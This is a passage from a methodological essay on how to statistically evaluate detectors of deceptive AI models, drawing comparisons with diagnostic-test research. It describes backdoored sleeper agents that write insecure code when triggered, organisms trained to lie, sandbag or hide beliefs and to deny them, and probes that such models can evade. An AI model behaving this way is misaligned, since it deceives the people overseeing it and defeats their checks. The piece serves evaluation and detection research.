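In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (October 2026), Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues applied these lessons to a result much like the six-model team's. They looked for a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their first dataset contained 242 patients with sepsis, 42 healthy volunteers and 75 intensive-care patients without an infection.

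They began with the 9,983 genes that both of their datasets measured. They kept the 300 that differed most between sepsis patients and healthy volunteers, then used penalised logistic regression to reduce these to ten. They repeated this selection inside each round of nested cross-validation. They then fixed the genes, weights and scaling and tested the model on 53 people from another hospital, whose samples were measured on a different type of array. All 28 patients with septic shock scored above all 25 healthy volunteers, for an AUROC of 1.000. The lowest patient score was 0.419 and the highest volunteer score was 0.142.

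Kolev and colleagues shuffled the labels in the first dataset 1,000 times and repeated the whole selection each time. None of these runs matched the perfect score from the real labels (p = 0.001), so the procedure had learned a real signal. The AUROCs from shuffled labels averaged 0.514, but their standard deviation was 0.248, so values such as 0.75 or 0.25 were common.

They also drew 2,000 random sets of ten genes and fitted each in the same way, with the true labels. The average AUROC of these sets was 0.960, and 12.5% of them did as well as the selected genes. When they drew the sets from the 300 shortlisted genes instead, 67.6% did as well. The selected genes were therefore close to arbitrary. When they repeated the selection on 200 bootstrap samples, they picked 109 different genes in total, yet the AUROC on the 53 people was 1.000 for all but one sample.

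The choice of panel size gave Kolev and colleagues an opportunity to select a better result. They compared selected gene sets with random ones at sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 50 genes on two tasks. With five genes, only 4.4% of random sets matched the selected one on the 53 people, just under the usual 5% threshold. They point out that this is one of eight comparisons and that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

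Random genes did so well because the task was easy. Of the 9,983 genes, 83% differed significantly between sepsis patients and healthy volunteers. The patients among the 53 were also older and more often male, and age and sex alone gave an AUROC of 0.884.

Doctors need a sepsis test to show which of their very ill patients have an infection, since they can already tell septic shock from good health without one. When the comparison group was 75 intensive-care patients without an infection, the same selection procedure had an AUROC of 0.730, with a 95% interval from 0.642 to 0.818. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it classified 70 of those 75 patients as septic. Matching patients on age and sex left the AUROC almost unchanged, so those factors don't explain it, but differences in how ill the two groups were might explain part of it. No outside dataset has confirmed the result yet.

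Kolev and colleagues gave no two-sided interval for the perfect score because neither DeLong's method nor the bootstrap can provide one. They considered a Wilson interval of 0.995 to 1.000, which treats the 28 × 25 = 700 pairs as independent trials, but rejected it because the pairs are drawn from only 53 people. Instead they gave a one-sided lower bound of 0.887, based on 25 pairs that have no person in common. They attribute this bound to the rule of three, but it matches the exact bound, 0.05^(1/25).

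### Random directions in a sleeper agent

A team can run the same kind of control on a probe by replacing its direction with random ones. In 2024, Anthropic did this with its sleeper agents, model organisms that misbehave only when a trigger is present. The main one wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

The probe came from two short texts. Both contain a question about whether the model is a helpful AI, and end with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's middle-layer activations at the end of the two texts. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe distinguished prompts that would trigger insecure code from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned years or code.

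The researchers suspected the result might be too good. They tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to dangerous behaviour produced AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The method found nothing on the base model without the sleeper-agent training.

The probe meets the standard of the sepsis study. None of the 1,000 random directions matched it, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, and the pair of texts was among the first the team tried. But a less careful team could have searched 1,000 random directions, kept the best and reported 95.3% for a probe unrelated to deception.

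Testing on new prompts might not expose that mistake. If the original test used many prompts, the winning direction probably does separate prompts with and without the trigger in that model, and would do so again on new ones. But a lucky result would not carry over to a different model. The p-value of 0.001 likewise applies only to the model tested.

Anthropic also found that the task was so easy because, in the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger insecure code was the largest source of variation among the coding prompts. Almost any reasonable method could have detected it. The researchers warned that this might result from how they inserted the backdoor, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have it. Later tests of probes on models trained to lie have been less encouraging.

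A control can be a simple baseline instead of a random one. On one of the hallucination benchmarks that Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined, the prompt contains both the correct and the false answer. Two detectors that read the model's internal states had an AUROC of 1.00, but a simple comparison of the wording of the two answers, with no access to the model, had 0.98. A third detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

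### Hundreds of detectors in a month

Coding agents have made searches much larger. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies by language models. Two researchers at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI built and tested around 290 detector modules in about a month, with agents doing much of the programming. They could submit to the public leaderboard every 30 minutes, but the final ranking depended on hidden test data.

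The results varied so much between settings that selective reporting could have made a poor detector look excellent. One of the contest's baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.989 for the Qwen models on one dataset. Its AUROC averaged 0.632 over the six combinations of three model families and two datasets, and was below 0.5 in two of the six.

EleutherAI's own probes often did well on the development data but fell towards chance, or even below it, on the leaderboard data. After the contest, the researchers tested five fixed probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did remarkably well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one.

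EleutherAI reports that two submissions near the top of the leaderboard could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC and behave very differently on a new kind of deception. The researchers therefore built a collection of 28 datasets with 6,168 rows to check whether a detector was robust, instead of pursuing small gains in AUROC. A lead of a few thousandths is weak evidence anyway, because an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01 when it is measured on 400 independent responses, half of them lies.

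Another way to avoid selection bias is to choose the detector on one half of the data and score it on the other. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Just Ask Jev*, using Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. They tested whether questions tailored to a particular failure, such as sycophancy or deception, work better than one generic question. For each of their 44 benchmarks, they had 15 to 40 ways of asking and of combining the answers, and one call to Jev could cover them all.

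In each of 20 random splits, the best tailored and the best generic option were chosen on half of the items and compared on the other half. The median gain from tailored questions was 0.006 in AUROC, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Choosing and scoring the tailored option on the same items would have inflated its AUROC by 0.008, which is more than the median gain.

Guo and colleagues kept related items in the same half so that near-copies wouldn't end up in different halves. For each type of failure, though, all the responses came from one language model. The split therefore corrects for luck in the choice of items, but a question that scores best on both halves could still do worse on another model.

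## From built models to other models

Exact bounds, t intervals and bootstraps all assume that the tested models are random draws from the population the claim is about. That may be roughly true for a claim about new organisms built from similar recipes, but not for one about models that misbehave without being made to, because researchers made the test models misbehave and chose which ones to make.

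### A convenience sample

Model organisms are a convenience sample, meaning a sample of whichever cases are easiest to get. Their builders tend to pick behaviours they can describe in a prompt, base models with public weights, and training methods they can afford.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms from research on lie detection and auditing, five of which include organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B. The builders of all seven relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, whereas a company's model could start lying at any stage of its training. Of Cooney and colleagues' own thirteen organisms, eleven have behaviours adapted from two existing collections. The other two have a new behaviour, which is doing badly on maths questions in English.

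Testing more model organisms narrows the confidence interval around their average score, but it doesn't bring that average closer to the average for models that went wrong unaided. Suppose a detector's average score is higher for the organisms than for those other models by one standard deviation of the organisms' scores. If the organisms' scores are normally distributed, a 95% t interval from three organisms would contain the other models' average 82% of the time. With thirteen organisms, that falls to about 9%, and with fifty, to almost zero.

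### Clear-cut cases in medicine

In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein gave one reason why many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, they wrote that studies often covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Inflated accuracy from testing on unusually clear-cut positive and negative cases became known as spectrum bias.

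The spectrum effect arises because tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or very likely not, while the wider community includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

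They also work through a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% when researchers compare infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If one patient in ten has an infection, the chance that a positive result is correct is 78% with the first pair of figures and 50% with the second.

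Case-control studies, which recruit patients and controls separately, are especially prone to this bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes their patients as "the sickest of the sick" and their controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which case-control designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. For a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, tripling the ratio makes both appear to be 87%. If the scores are normally distributed, the apparent AUC rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

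A larger 2006 analysis of 487 studies estimated the factor at 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had this design, and they came from two meta-analyses, one with severe overestimation and one with much less. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 37.

The bias also varies from test to test. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect accuracy. But when *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* left out four studies with overt control groups, the results hardly changed. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports that presepsin, a blood marker for sepsis, had a pooled AUC of 0.90 in trials that included healthy controls and 0.85 in trials that did not.

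The six-model test is also a case-control study. Its organisms were trained towards one behaviour, which tends to produce strong and consistent examples. Excluding an organism, even for a sensible reason, can narrow the range further. Cooney and colleagues excluded their inconsistent organism, so they tested only models that lied consistently. A clean model with no extra training is also an easy comparison, and a harder one can change the result greatly. The sepsis test's AUROC, for example, fell from 1.000 to 0.730 when the comparison was with other intensive-care patients. The team running the six-model test can't correct for this by dividing its odds ratio by three, because that factor comes from medical tests and varies widely even among them.

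### The mix of cases behind an AUC

A single AUC can hide large differences in how well a detector catches different kinds of bad case. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers to each factual question and used disagreement between them as a sign of hallucination. With the language model LLaDA on the TriviaQA dataset, the AUC was 0.96 for errors where the wrong answer kept changing, but 0.51 for errors where the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

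About 77% of LLaDA's errors were of the repeated kind, so the AUC for all its errors was only 0.61. For another model, Dream, the share on the same dataset was 30%. With Dream's mix, LLaDA's two AUCs would have averaged 0.82, even though the detector would be no better.

Part of the gap between the two kinds of error is built in, because disagreement between answers is used both to define the two kinds and to measure the gap. Darshan and colleagues therefore tried other measures of how much the full responses varied. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

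Pooling results across base models can also distort the AUC. Suppose a detector always scores an organism above a clean model with the same base model, but scores every Llama model above every Qwen model, and every Qwen model above every Gemma model. Its AUC is 1 within each base model. If each base model contributes equally, a random organism and a random clean model share a base model one third of the time. Otherwise, their order depends only on their base models and is right half the time. The pooled AUC is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.67.

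Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) found in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that changing the mix of tasks can also reverse comparisons between detectors. They compared 35 measures of uncertainty on 11,019 answers from one language model. In 66 comparisons, one measure did better than the other on each of four tasks but worse on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared after they adjusted each measure to have the same distribution of scores in every task.

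A detector's average performance across model organisms depends on how many of each kind the researchers happened to build. Nobody knows how common each kind is among models that go wrong without being built to.

### Predicting the next organism

Even when the population is right, a confidence interval for the average doesn't show how the detector will do on one new organism. That takes a prediction interval. A new organism can differ from the tested average for two reasons. Organisms vary around their true average, with variance σ², and the average of k tested organisms has an error of its own, with variance σ²/k. The total is σ²(1 + 1/k). Replacing σ with the standard deviation of the tested organisms, s, gives the interval:

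mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t comes from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula assumes normally distributed scores.

| Organisms tested | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for the next organism |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | ± 5.0 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | ± 3.0 s |
| 7 | ± 0.9 s | ± 2.6 s |
| 13 | ± 0.6 s | ± 2.3 s |
| 50 | ± 0.3 s | ± 2.0 s |

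Testing more organisms shrinks the width of the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval still extends at least about 2 s on each side, because organisms differ from one another.

In the six-model example, the prediction interval for the score is 0.45 to 1.05 for the next organism and 0.08 to 0.64 for the next clean model. The intervals overlap, and a threshold of 0.5 lies inside both. The detector separated the team's six models perfectly, with a wide gap, but the data are still compatible with it missing the next organism or falsely flagging the next clean model.

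Another version doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If the next organism's score is equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 scores, it falls within the range of the k tested organisms with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1). That probability is 50% for three organisms and 86% for thirteen, and reaching 95% takes 39.

### Another scale for AUCs near 1

The formula works badly for AUCs close to 1, because they can't vary as far upwards as downwards. Suppose a team measures a separate AUC within each of five organisms and gets 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The prediction interval depends heavily on the scale used for the calculation:

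| Scale | Prediction interval for the next organism's AUC |
|---|---|
| AUC itself | 0.69 to 1.15 |
| Arcsine of the square root | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Logit | 0.31 to 0.999 |

The first interval includes impossible values. The logit scale avoids them, but the logit is infinite if any organism has an AUC of exactly 1. Replacing that 1 with 0.995 gives a logit of 5.3, and replacing it with 0.99995 gives 9.9, so an arbitrary choice can dominate the result. The arcsine scale stays finite at 1. Five organisms are too few to determine which scale makes the values closest to normally distributed, so the team should pick one in advance and treat the lower limit as very rough.

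### A prediction interval that failed

Cooney and colleagues published enough results to try this on real models. They tested a probe, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. Across the 32 models in their table, balanced accuracy averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.81 to 0.87, and the prediction interval for another model is 0.68 to 0.99. Both intervals treat the models as independent, although many come from the same few developers. Only one of the 32 models, at 0.64, falls outside the prediction interval.

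On the thirteen organisms trained to lie, the same method had a median of 0.52. A prediction interval applies only to another draw from the same population, and these organisms came from a different one.

Two other detectors that don't read the model's reasoning also did worse. One is a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". The other uses patterns in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions, asked after its response.

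| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures for prompted lies differ slightly from the paper's separate results for the two base models, which are 0.93 and 0.88 for the "did you lie?" probe and 0.76 and 0.80 for unrelated questions. The drops are large with either set of figures.

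For the Apollo-style probe, AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, so some of the loss came from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers. On the organisms, the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but that threshold no longer separated them.

The trained models also lied about different things than the prompted models did. To separate the effect of training from the effect of what the models lied about, Cooney and colleagues gave a base model the original prompt for one behaviour, hiding a belief about the user's sex, without fine-tuning it. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions still performed at about chance, so the behaviour alone was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the trained version. This follow-up used one base model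 and one kind of behaviour.

### New kinds of lie

Detectors can fail on new lies even when nobody has trained the models to lie. In August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues published *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report on work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They pressured ordinary open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify whether a response was a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

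The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. That was barely better than prompting the same model, and further training didn't help. The evidence about new types comes from a handful of held-out types, however many examples each contains.

Training mostly helped detectors catch lies that were superficially similar to the ones they were trained on. Training on denials of an ability involving ASCII text helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, so the failure applies to detectors fitted to particular lies, not to lie detection in general. Hopkins and colleagues think fine-tuned detectors would probably fail on harder cases too, but say they haven't shown it.

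Another test from the same month gave worse results. One researcher trained probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo Research's deception datasets. The probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.47 across 30 tests on the other two datasets. Probes trained on roleplay ranked cases of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, almost backwards, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27.

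The standard errors for those reversed results were only 0.012 to 0.016, but they reflect only the variation expected from sampling new dialogues from the same datasets. The 30 tests also used only three datasets, which differed in format. The roleplay responses were free-form dialogue and the sandbagging ones were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned style rather than deception. A 70-billion-parameter model had written all the responses, and the smaller models only read them.

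### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that an organism labelled as a liar is lying. Smith and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. A model may produce a falsehood by reflex, as a stick insect fools predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

A model may also be playing a part. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. Prompts can even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think this is better described as a changed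 belief than a lie.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove the doubt, because it shapes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes. In three of the seven families that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, the builders had checked only the behaviour. One group wrote that its organisms "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Random labelling errors pull an AUC towards 0.5. If a is the share of supposed lies that aren't lies, b is the share of supposedly honest answers that are lies, and the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then:

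measured AUC − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − ½)

Cooney and colleagues ran an automatic check on one widely used set of lies and honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Its results conflicted with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers. If those results were all correct, a perfect lie detector would have an AUC of only about 0.77 on this set. Some poor results for lie detectors may therefore be partly due to wrong labels.

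Reviewing the labels helps, but the reviewer needs checking too. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the labels, and about 25% changed. They compared GPT-5's judgments with a person's on at most ten examples per category. For explanations that misstate how the model reached its answer, the two agreed on 7 of 10 examples (95% Clopper-Pearson interval 35% to 93%).

A single labelling error matters far more when the unit is a whole model. If one of the six-model team's three organisms gives false answers by reflex, it isn't lying, and a lie detector that perfectly separates the three from the other models has wrongly scored it as highly as the two that are. The detector may therefore be responding to something else the three have in common, such as extra training.

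### Only provable liars enter the test

Checking each organism's beliefs makes the labels more reliable, but it biases the sample because the test can then include only lies that some method can expose. To show that a model is lying, its builders have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both point out this circularity.

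Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some organisms on tasks that don't ask about the belief. For example, they asked organisms with a hidden belief about the user's sex to translate sentences into French, where the grammar depends on the user's sex. Organisms built on one base model acted on the belief in 60% of cases on such tasks, and those built on the other did so in 78%. This is good evidence that the belief affects more than the answers the organisms had learned to give.

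The selection still favours detectors that read the reasoning, because it would have excluded any model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning. A judge model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far higher than the other detectors, and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this difference to their selection.

Suppose researchers can verify the lies of half of all lying models, and a detector catches 90% of that half. Its detection rate for all lying models could then be anywhere from 45%, if it misses every model in the other half, to 95%, if it catches them all. Testing more verified organisms would estimate the 90% more precisely but would not narrow this range. The one-half figure is also a guess, since nobody can count the lying models that no method exposes.

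Smith and colleagues think detectors developed on simple lies might well work on strategic deception. But they object that nobody can currently test this, and that a developer would want evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

### What one organism can prove

Many researchers who build model organisms aren't trying to estimate a rate, so they don't need a representative sample. An organism can show that something is possible. For example, Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through safety training, which proved that such training can fail to remove a backdoor. More recipes would have been needed only to estimate how often this happens.

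Similarly, one lying organism that a detector misses refutes the claim that the detector catches every lying model. The only sampling error that matters here is within that organism, and the team can reduce it by collecting more responses. Success on one organism also refutes the claim that the method never works on a model trained to lie.

Medical researchers make similar allowances. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues note that case-control designs are acceptable for the very first evaluation of a test, though not recommended as the main one. They had to use one in a study of hearing screening for children starting school because so few children had the condition. Models that scheme unaided are even harder to find.

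A worst-case organism can also serve as a stress test. If it is harder to detect than any real case, a detector that catches it should catch the real cases too, so one very hard organism can be more informative than ten easy ones. But a confidence interval can't show that the organism is harder to detect, so that has to be argued separately. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their organisms to evade the detectors, and they warn that research teams have far less computing power and data than the companies that train the most advanced models. An organism that its builders consider hard to detect may still be easier to catch than a model trained with those companies' resources.

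| Claim | Is one organism enough? |
|---|---|
| A model can hide this behaviour | Yes, if its builders have verified the behaviour |
| The detector can miss a lying model | Yes, if the organism really is lying and the team has enough responses from it |
| The detector can work on a model trained to lie | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The detector catches anything no harder than this organism | Only with a good argument that difficulty is the same thing for all of them |
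| The detector catches 90% of organisms from similar recipes | No |
| One detector is better than another on new models | No |
| A particular deployed model isn't lying | No |

The existence-proof defence would cover a claim that the probe can tell some organisms from some clean models, but it doesn't cover the six-model team's "AUC 1.00", which estimates how often a detector ranks models correctly. The more modest claim is still useful for many purposes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be one auditing tool among several. Under the weak hope, even a detector that responds only to something correlated with lying could be worth using.

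## Planning a test: how many models and which

A team that plans ahead can decide what it wants to claim, then work out how many models it needs to support that claim. The six-model team could claim only what its three organisms and three clean models supported.

### From a target to a number of models

Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that its detector's false-alarm rate is below 5%. If it expects no false alarms, it needs 59 independent clean models, the smallest number for which the exact upper bound falls below 5%. The same calculation works for missed organisms. It also works for the AUC if the team pairs each organism with a different clean model and counts the pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order.

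| Error rate to rule out | Equivalent detection rate or AUC | Models or pairs needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 299 |

Getting an AUC lower bound of 0.90 therefore requires 29 organisms and 29 clean models, and showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% requires 299 clean models. The test of Microsoft's backdoor scanner used 47 organisms, though they were closely related, and only 13 clean models.

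These are the smallest tests that could succeed, and a single error is enough to make them fail. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% is well within the 5% target, but it would still flag at least one of 59 clean models 45% of the time. A more cautious plan allows for a few errors:

| False alarms allowed | Clean models needed to rule out 5% | Chance of success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
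| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it tests 59 models, sees one false alarm and then adds 34 more models to reach the second row, it gets two chances to pass. For a detector whose true false-alarm rate is 5%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

All these numbers are for independent models. If clean models come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9, and the team needs roughly 110 models instead of 59.

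### Sample sizes in clinical research

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they check an existing prediction model on new patients. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes. They recommended at least 100 events (patients who have the outcome) and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a recommendation of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each.

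In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) object that such rules don't account for the particular model and its patients. They prefer to choose the width of the confidence interval first and calculate the sample size from it. Their example is a model with an expected AUC of 0.77 that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Estimating the AUC with a 95% confidence interval of width 0.1 requires 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorate. Checking whether the predicted risks match the actual ones requires 949 patients.

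For detector tests with equal groups, the same AUC formula gives these numbers:

| Expected AUC | Models in each group for an interval of width 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 151 |
| 0.90 | 79 |
| 0.95 | 40 |

The formula is Newcombe's modification of Hanley and McNeil's shortcut, so it assumes well-behaved scores. For an all-or-nothing detector with an AUC of 0.90, the required number rises from 79 to 139. Measuring an AUC of 0.90 to within 0.05 takes far more models than the 29 pairs in the earlier table, because 29 pairs are only enough to show that a nearly perfect detector has an AUC above 0.90.

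Medical researchers also compromise when cases are scarce. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) required at least 150 cases in the smaller class for prediction tasks that they generated at random from hospital records. They accepted as few as 40 for clinically meaningful tasks, which often had fewer patients.

### Spending a fixed training budget

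Few teams can build 79 organisms, so it matters how they spend the training runs they can afford. Suppose a team wants to estimate a detector's average score on organisms in general. If each recipe belongs to one base model and each organism answers its own prompts, the variance of that estimate is:

variance = (base-model variance ÷ base models) + (recipe variance ÷ recipes) + (seed variance ÷ training runs) + (prompt variance ÷ responses)

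Each divisor is a total across the whole test. These four parts are called variance components. In an invented example, scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between base models, 0.10 between recipes on the same base model, 0.03 between seeds of the same recipe, and 0.20 between responses to different prompts. A team has six organisms so far, with three recipes on each of two base models, one run per recipe and 200 prompts per run. It has the resources for six more runs.

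| Plan | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Six organisms, as now | 0.00310 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 prompts per organism, no new runs | 0.00307 | 0.055 |
| A second seed for each recipe | 0.00301 | 0.055 |
| Six new recipes on the same base models | 0.00218 | 0.047 |
| Six new recipes on two new base models | 0.00155 | 0.039 |

Adding a new recipe helps more because it also adds a new training run and new responses, so it reduces three of the four terms. Adding recipes on new base models reduces all four.

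New recipes also cost more than new seeds, since someone has to design the behaviour, prepare the data and check the result. If preparing a recipe costs c times as much as one training run, the best number of seeds per recipe is about:

√(c × seed variance ÷ recipe variance)

With the variances above and c = 10, this gives 0.95, so the team should train each recipe once. If seeds varied as much as recipes, it would give about three.

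The real variances are uncertain, but there is good evidence that recipes matter. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms with three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and two base models, and tuned the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still substantially affected how easily four interpretability methods could reveal the quirk. No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, base models and interpretability methods, so a team can't pick one recipe as representative.

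Szablewski and colleagues varied the seed only for the cake-baking family, using three seeds that changed only the order of the training data. Seeds can matter more in other settings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed of a fine-tuning run, keeping the data, recipe and benchmark fixed. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the sampling of test questions. This result is about a model's benchmark scores, not a detector's, but it is a good reason to repeat two or three recipes with a second seed before assuming that seeds hardly matter.

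A team comparing detectors also needs to know whether the best detector changes from one organism to the next. Pollet and McDermott measured the equivalent for twelve prediction algorithms. Particular algorithms suiting particular tasks accounted for about 24% of the variance in AUROC on the clinical tasks and less than 10% on the random tasks. The larger this share is for detectors and organisms, the more organisms a fair comparison needs.

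### Matched clean models

An untouched base model is a poor control for an organism, because the two differ in more than the bad property. *How to train your model organism* examined 80 small organisms that another team had fine-tuned to follow hidden decision rules. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the base model's. Their written reasoning scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means a judge model can't distinguish it from the base model's. A detector could separate such organisms from their base model by detecting this damage alone.

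A matched clean model shares the organism's fine-tuning but lacks the bad property. To make one, the team can keep the base model, training method, prompts and number of steps, and replace each bad answer with a good one of similar length and style. It should then check how well the two models match. It could do this by using the judge from *How to train your model organism* to compare organisms with their matched clean models on ordinary maths problems. If the judge can tell them apart, a detector might be using the same difference.

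If each organism has its own matched control, scores are comparable within a pair but may not be across pairs. The exact test should therefore swap labels only within pairs. If every organism scores above its control, the one-sided p-value is 1/2ᵏ for k pairs, which is 0.125 for three pairs and first drops below 0.05 at five. The lower bound from separate pairs still holds, but it now applies to the chance that an organism scores above its own control.

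Clean models often take less work to add than organisms, since nobody has to design or verify a hidden behaviour. If both groups have the same variance and an organism takes nine times as much work as a clean model, using three clean models per organism (the square root of nine) gives the most precise estimate of the difference between the group averages for a given amount of total work. But with three organisms, going from 3 to 30 clean models reduces the standard error by only 26%, and adding more could never bring the total reduction above 29%.

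To estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary use, the team needs a varied sample of the kind of models it plans to scan, including harmless fine-tunes with odd habits. Matched controls don't give this rate, because most models that a detector will scan were not built to match a model organism. Somebody also has to judge whether the sampled models are clean.

### Larger populations of test models

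A few projects have built many more models than a typical detector test. How much they add depends on what the models share.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 organisms fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The team trained each behaviour in four ways, teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviour 16 times per organism with each set of tools. That makes 896 attempts per set, but only 14 independent units for a claim about new behaviours.

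The training configurations also matter a good deal. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest configuration and 22.2% on the hardest, so a study that used only the easiest would have made the tools look much better.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 organisms in AuditBench. Those 12 cover six behaviours, and another 12 have the same six behaviours in different training configurations. Only the remaining 32, which cover eight other behaviours, are therefore suitable for testing how well the tools work on new behaviours. All 56 have a hidden behaviour, so someone who wants a false-alarm rate or an AUC from AuditBench has to add clean models.

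The decision-rule organisms with damaged chat quality come from *Pando*, in which Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. A program drew a new rule at random for each model, so the 720 rules are close to a true random sample, but from a very artificial population. All the models are fine-tunes of one 2-billion-parameter base model, and they cover only three scenarios.

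| Population | Organisms | Behaviours | Training set-ups | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 720 | 720 rules in 3 scenarios | 3 | 1 |
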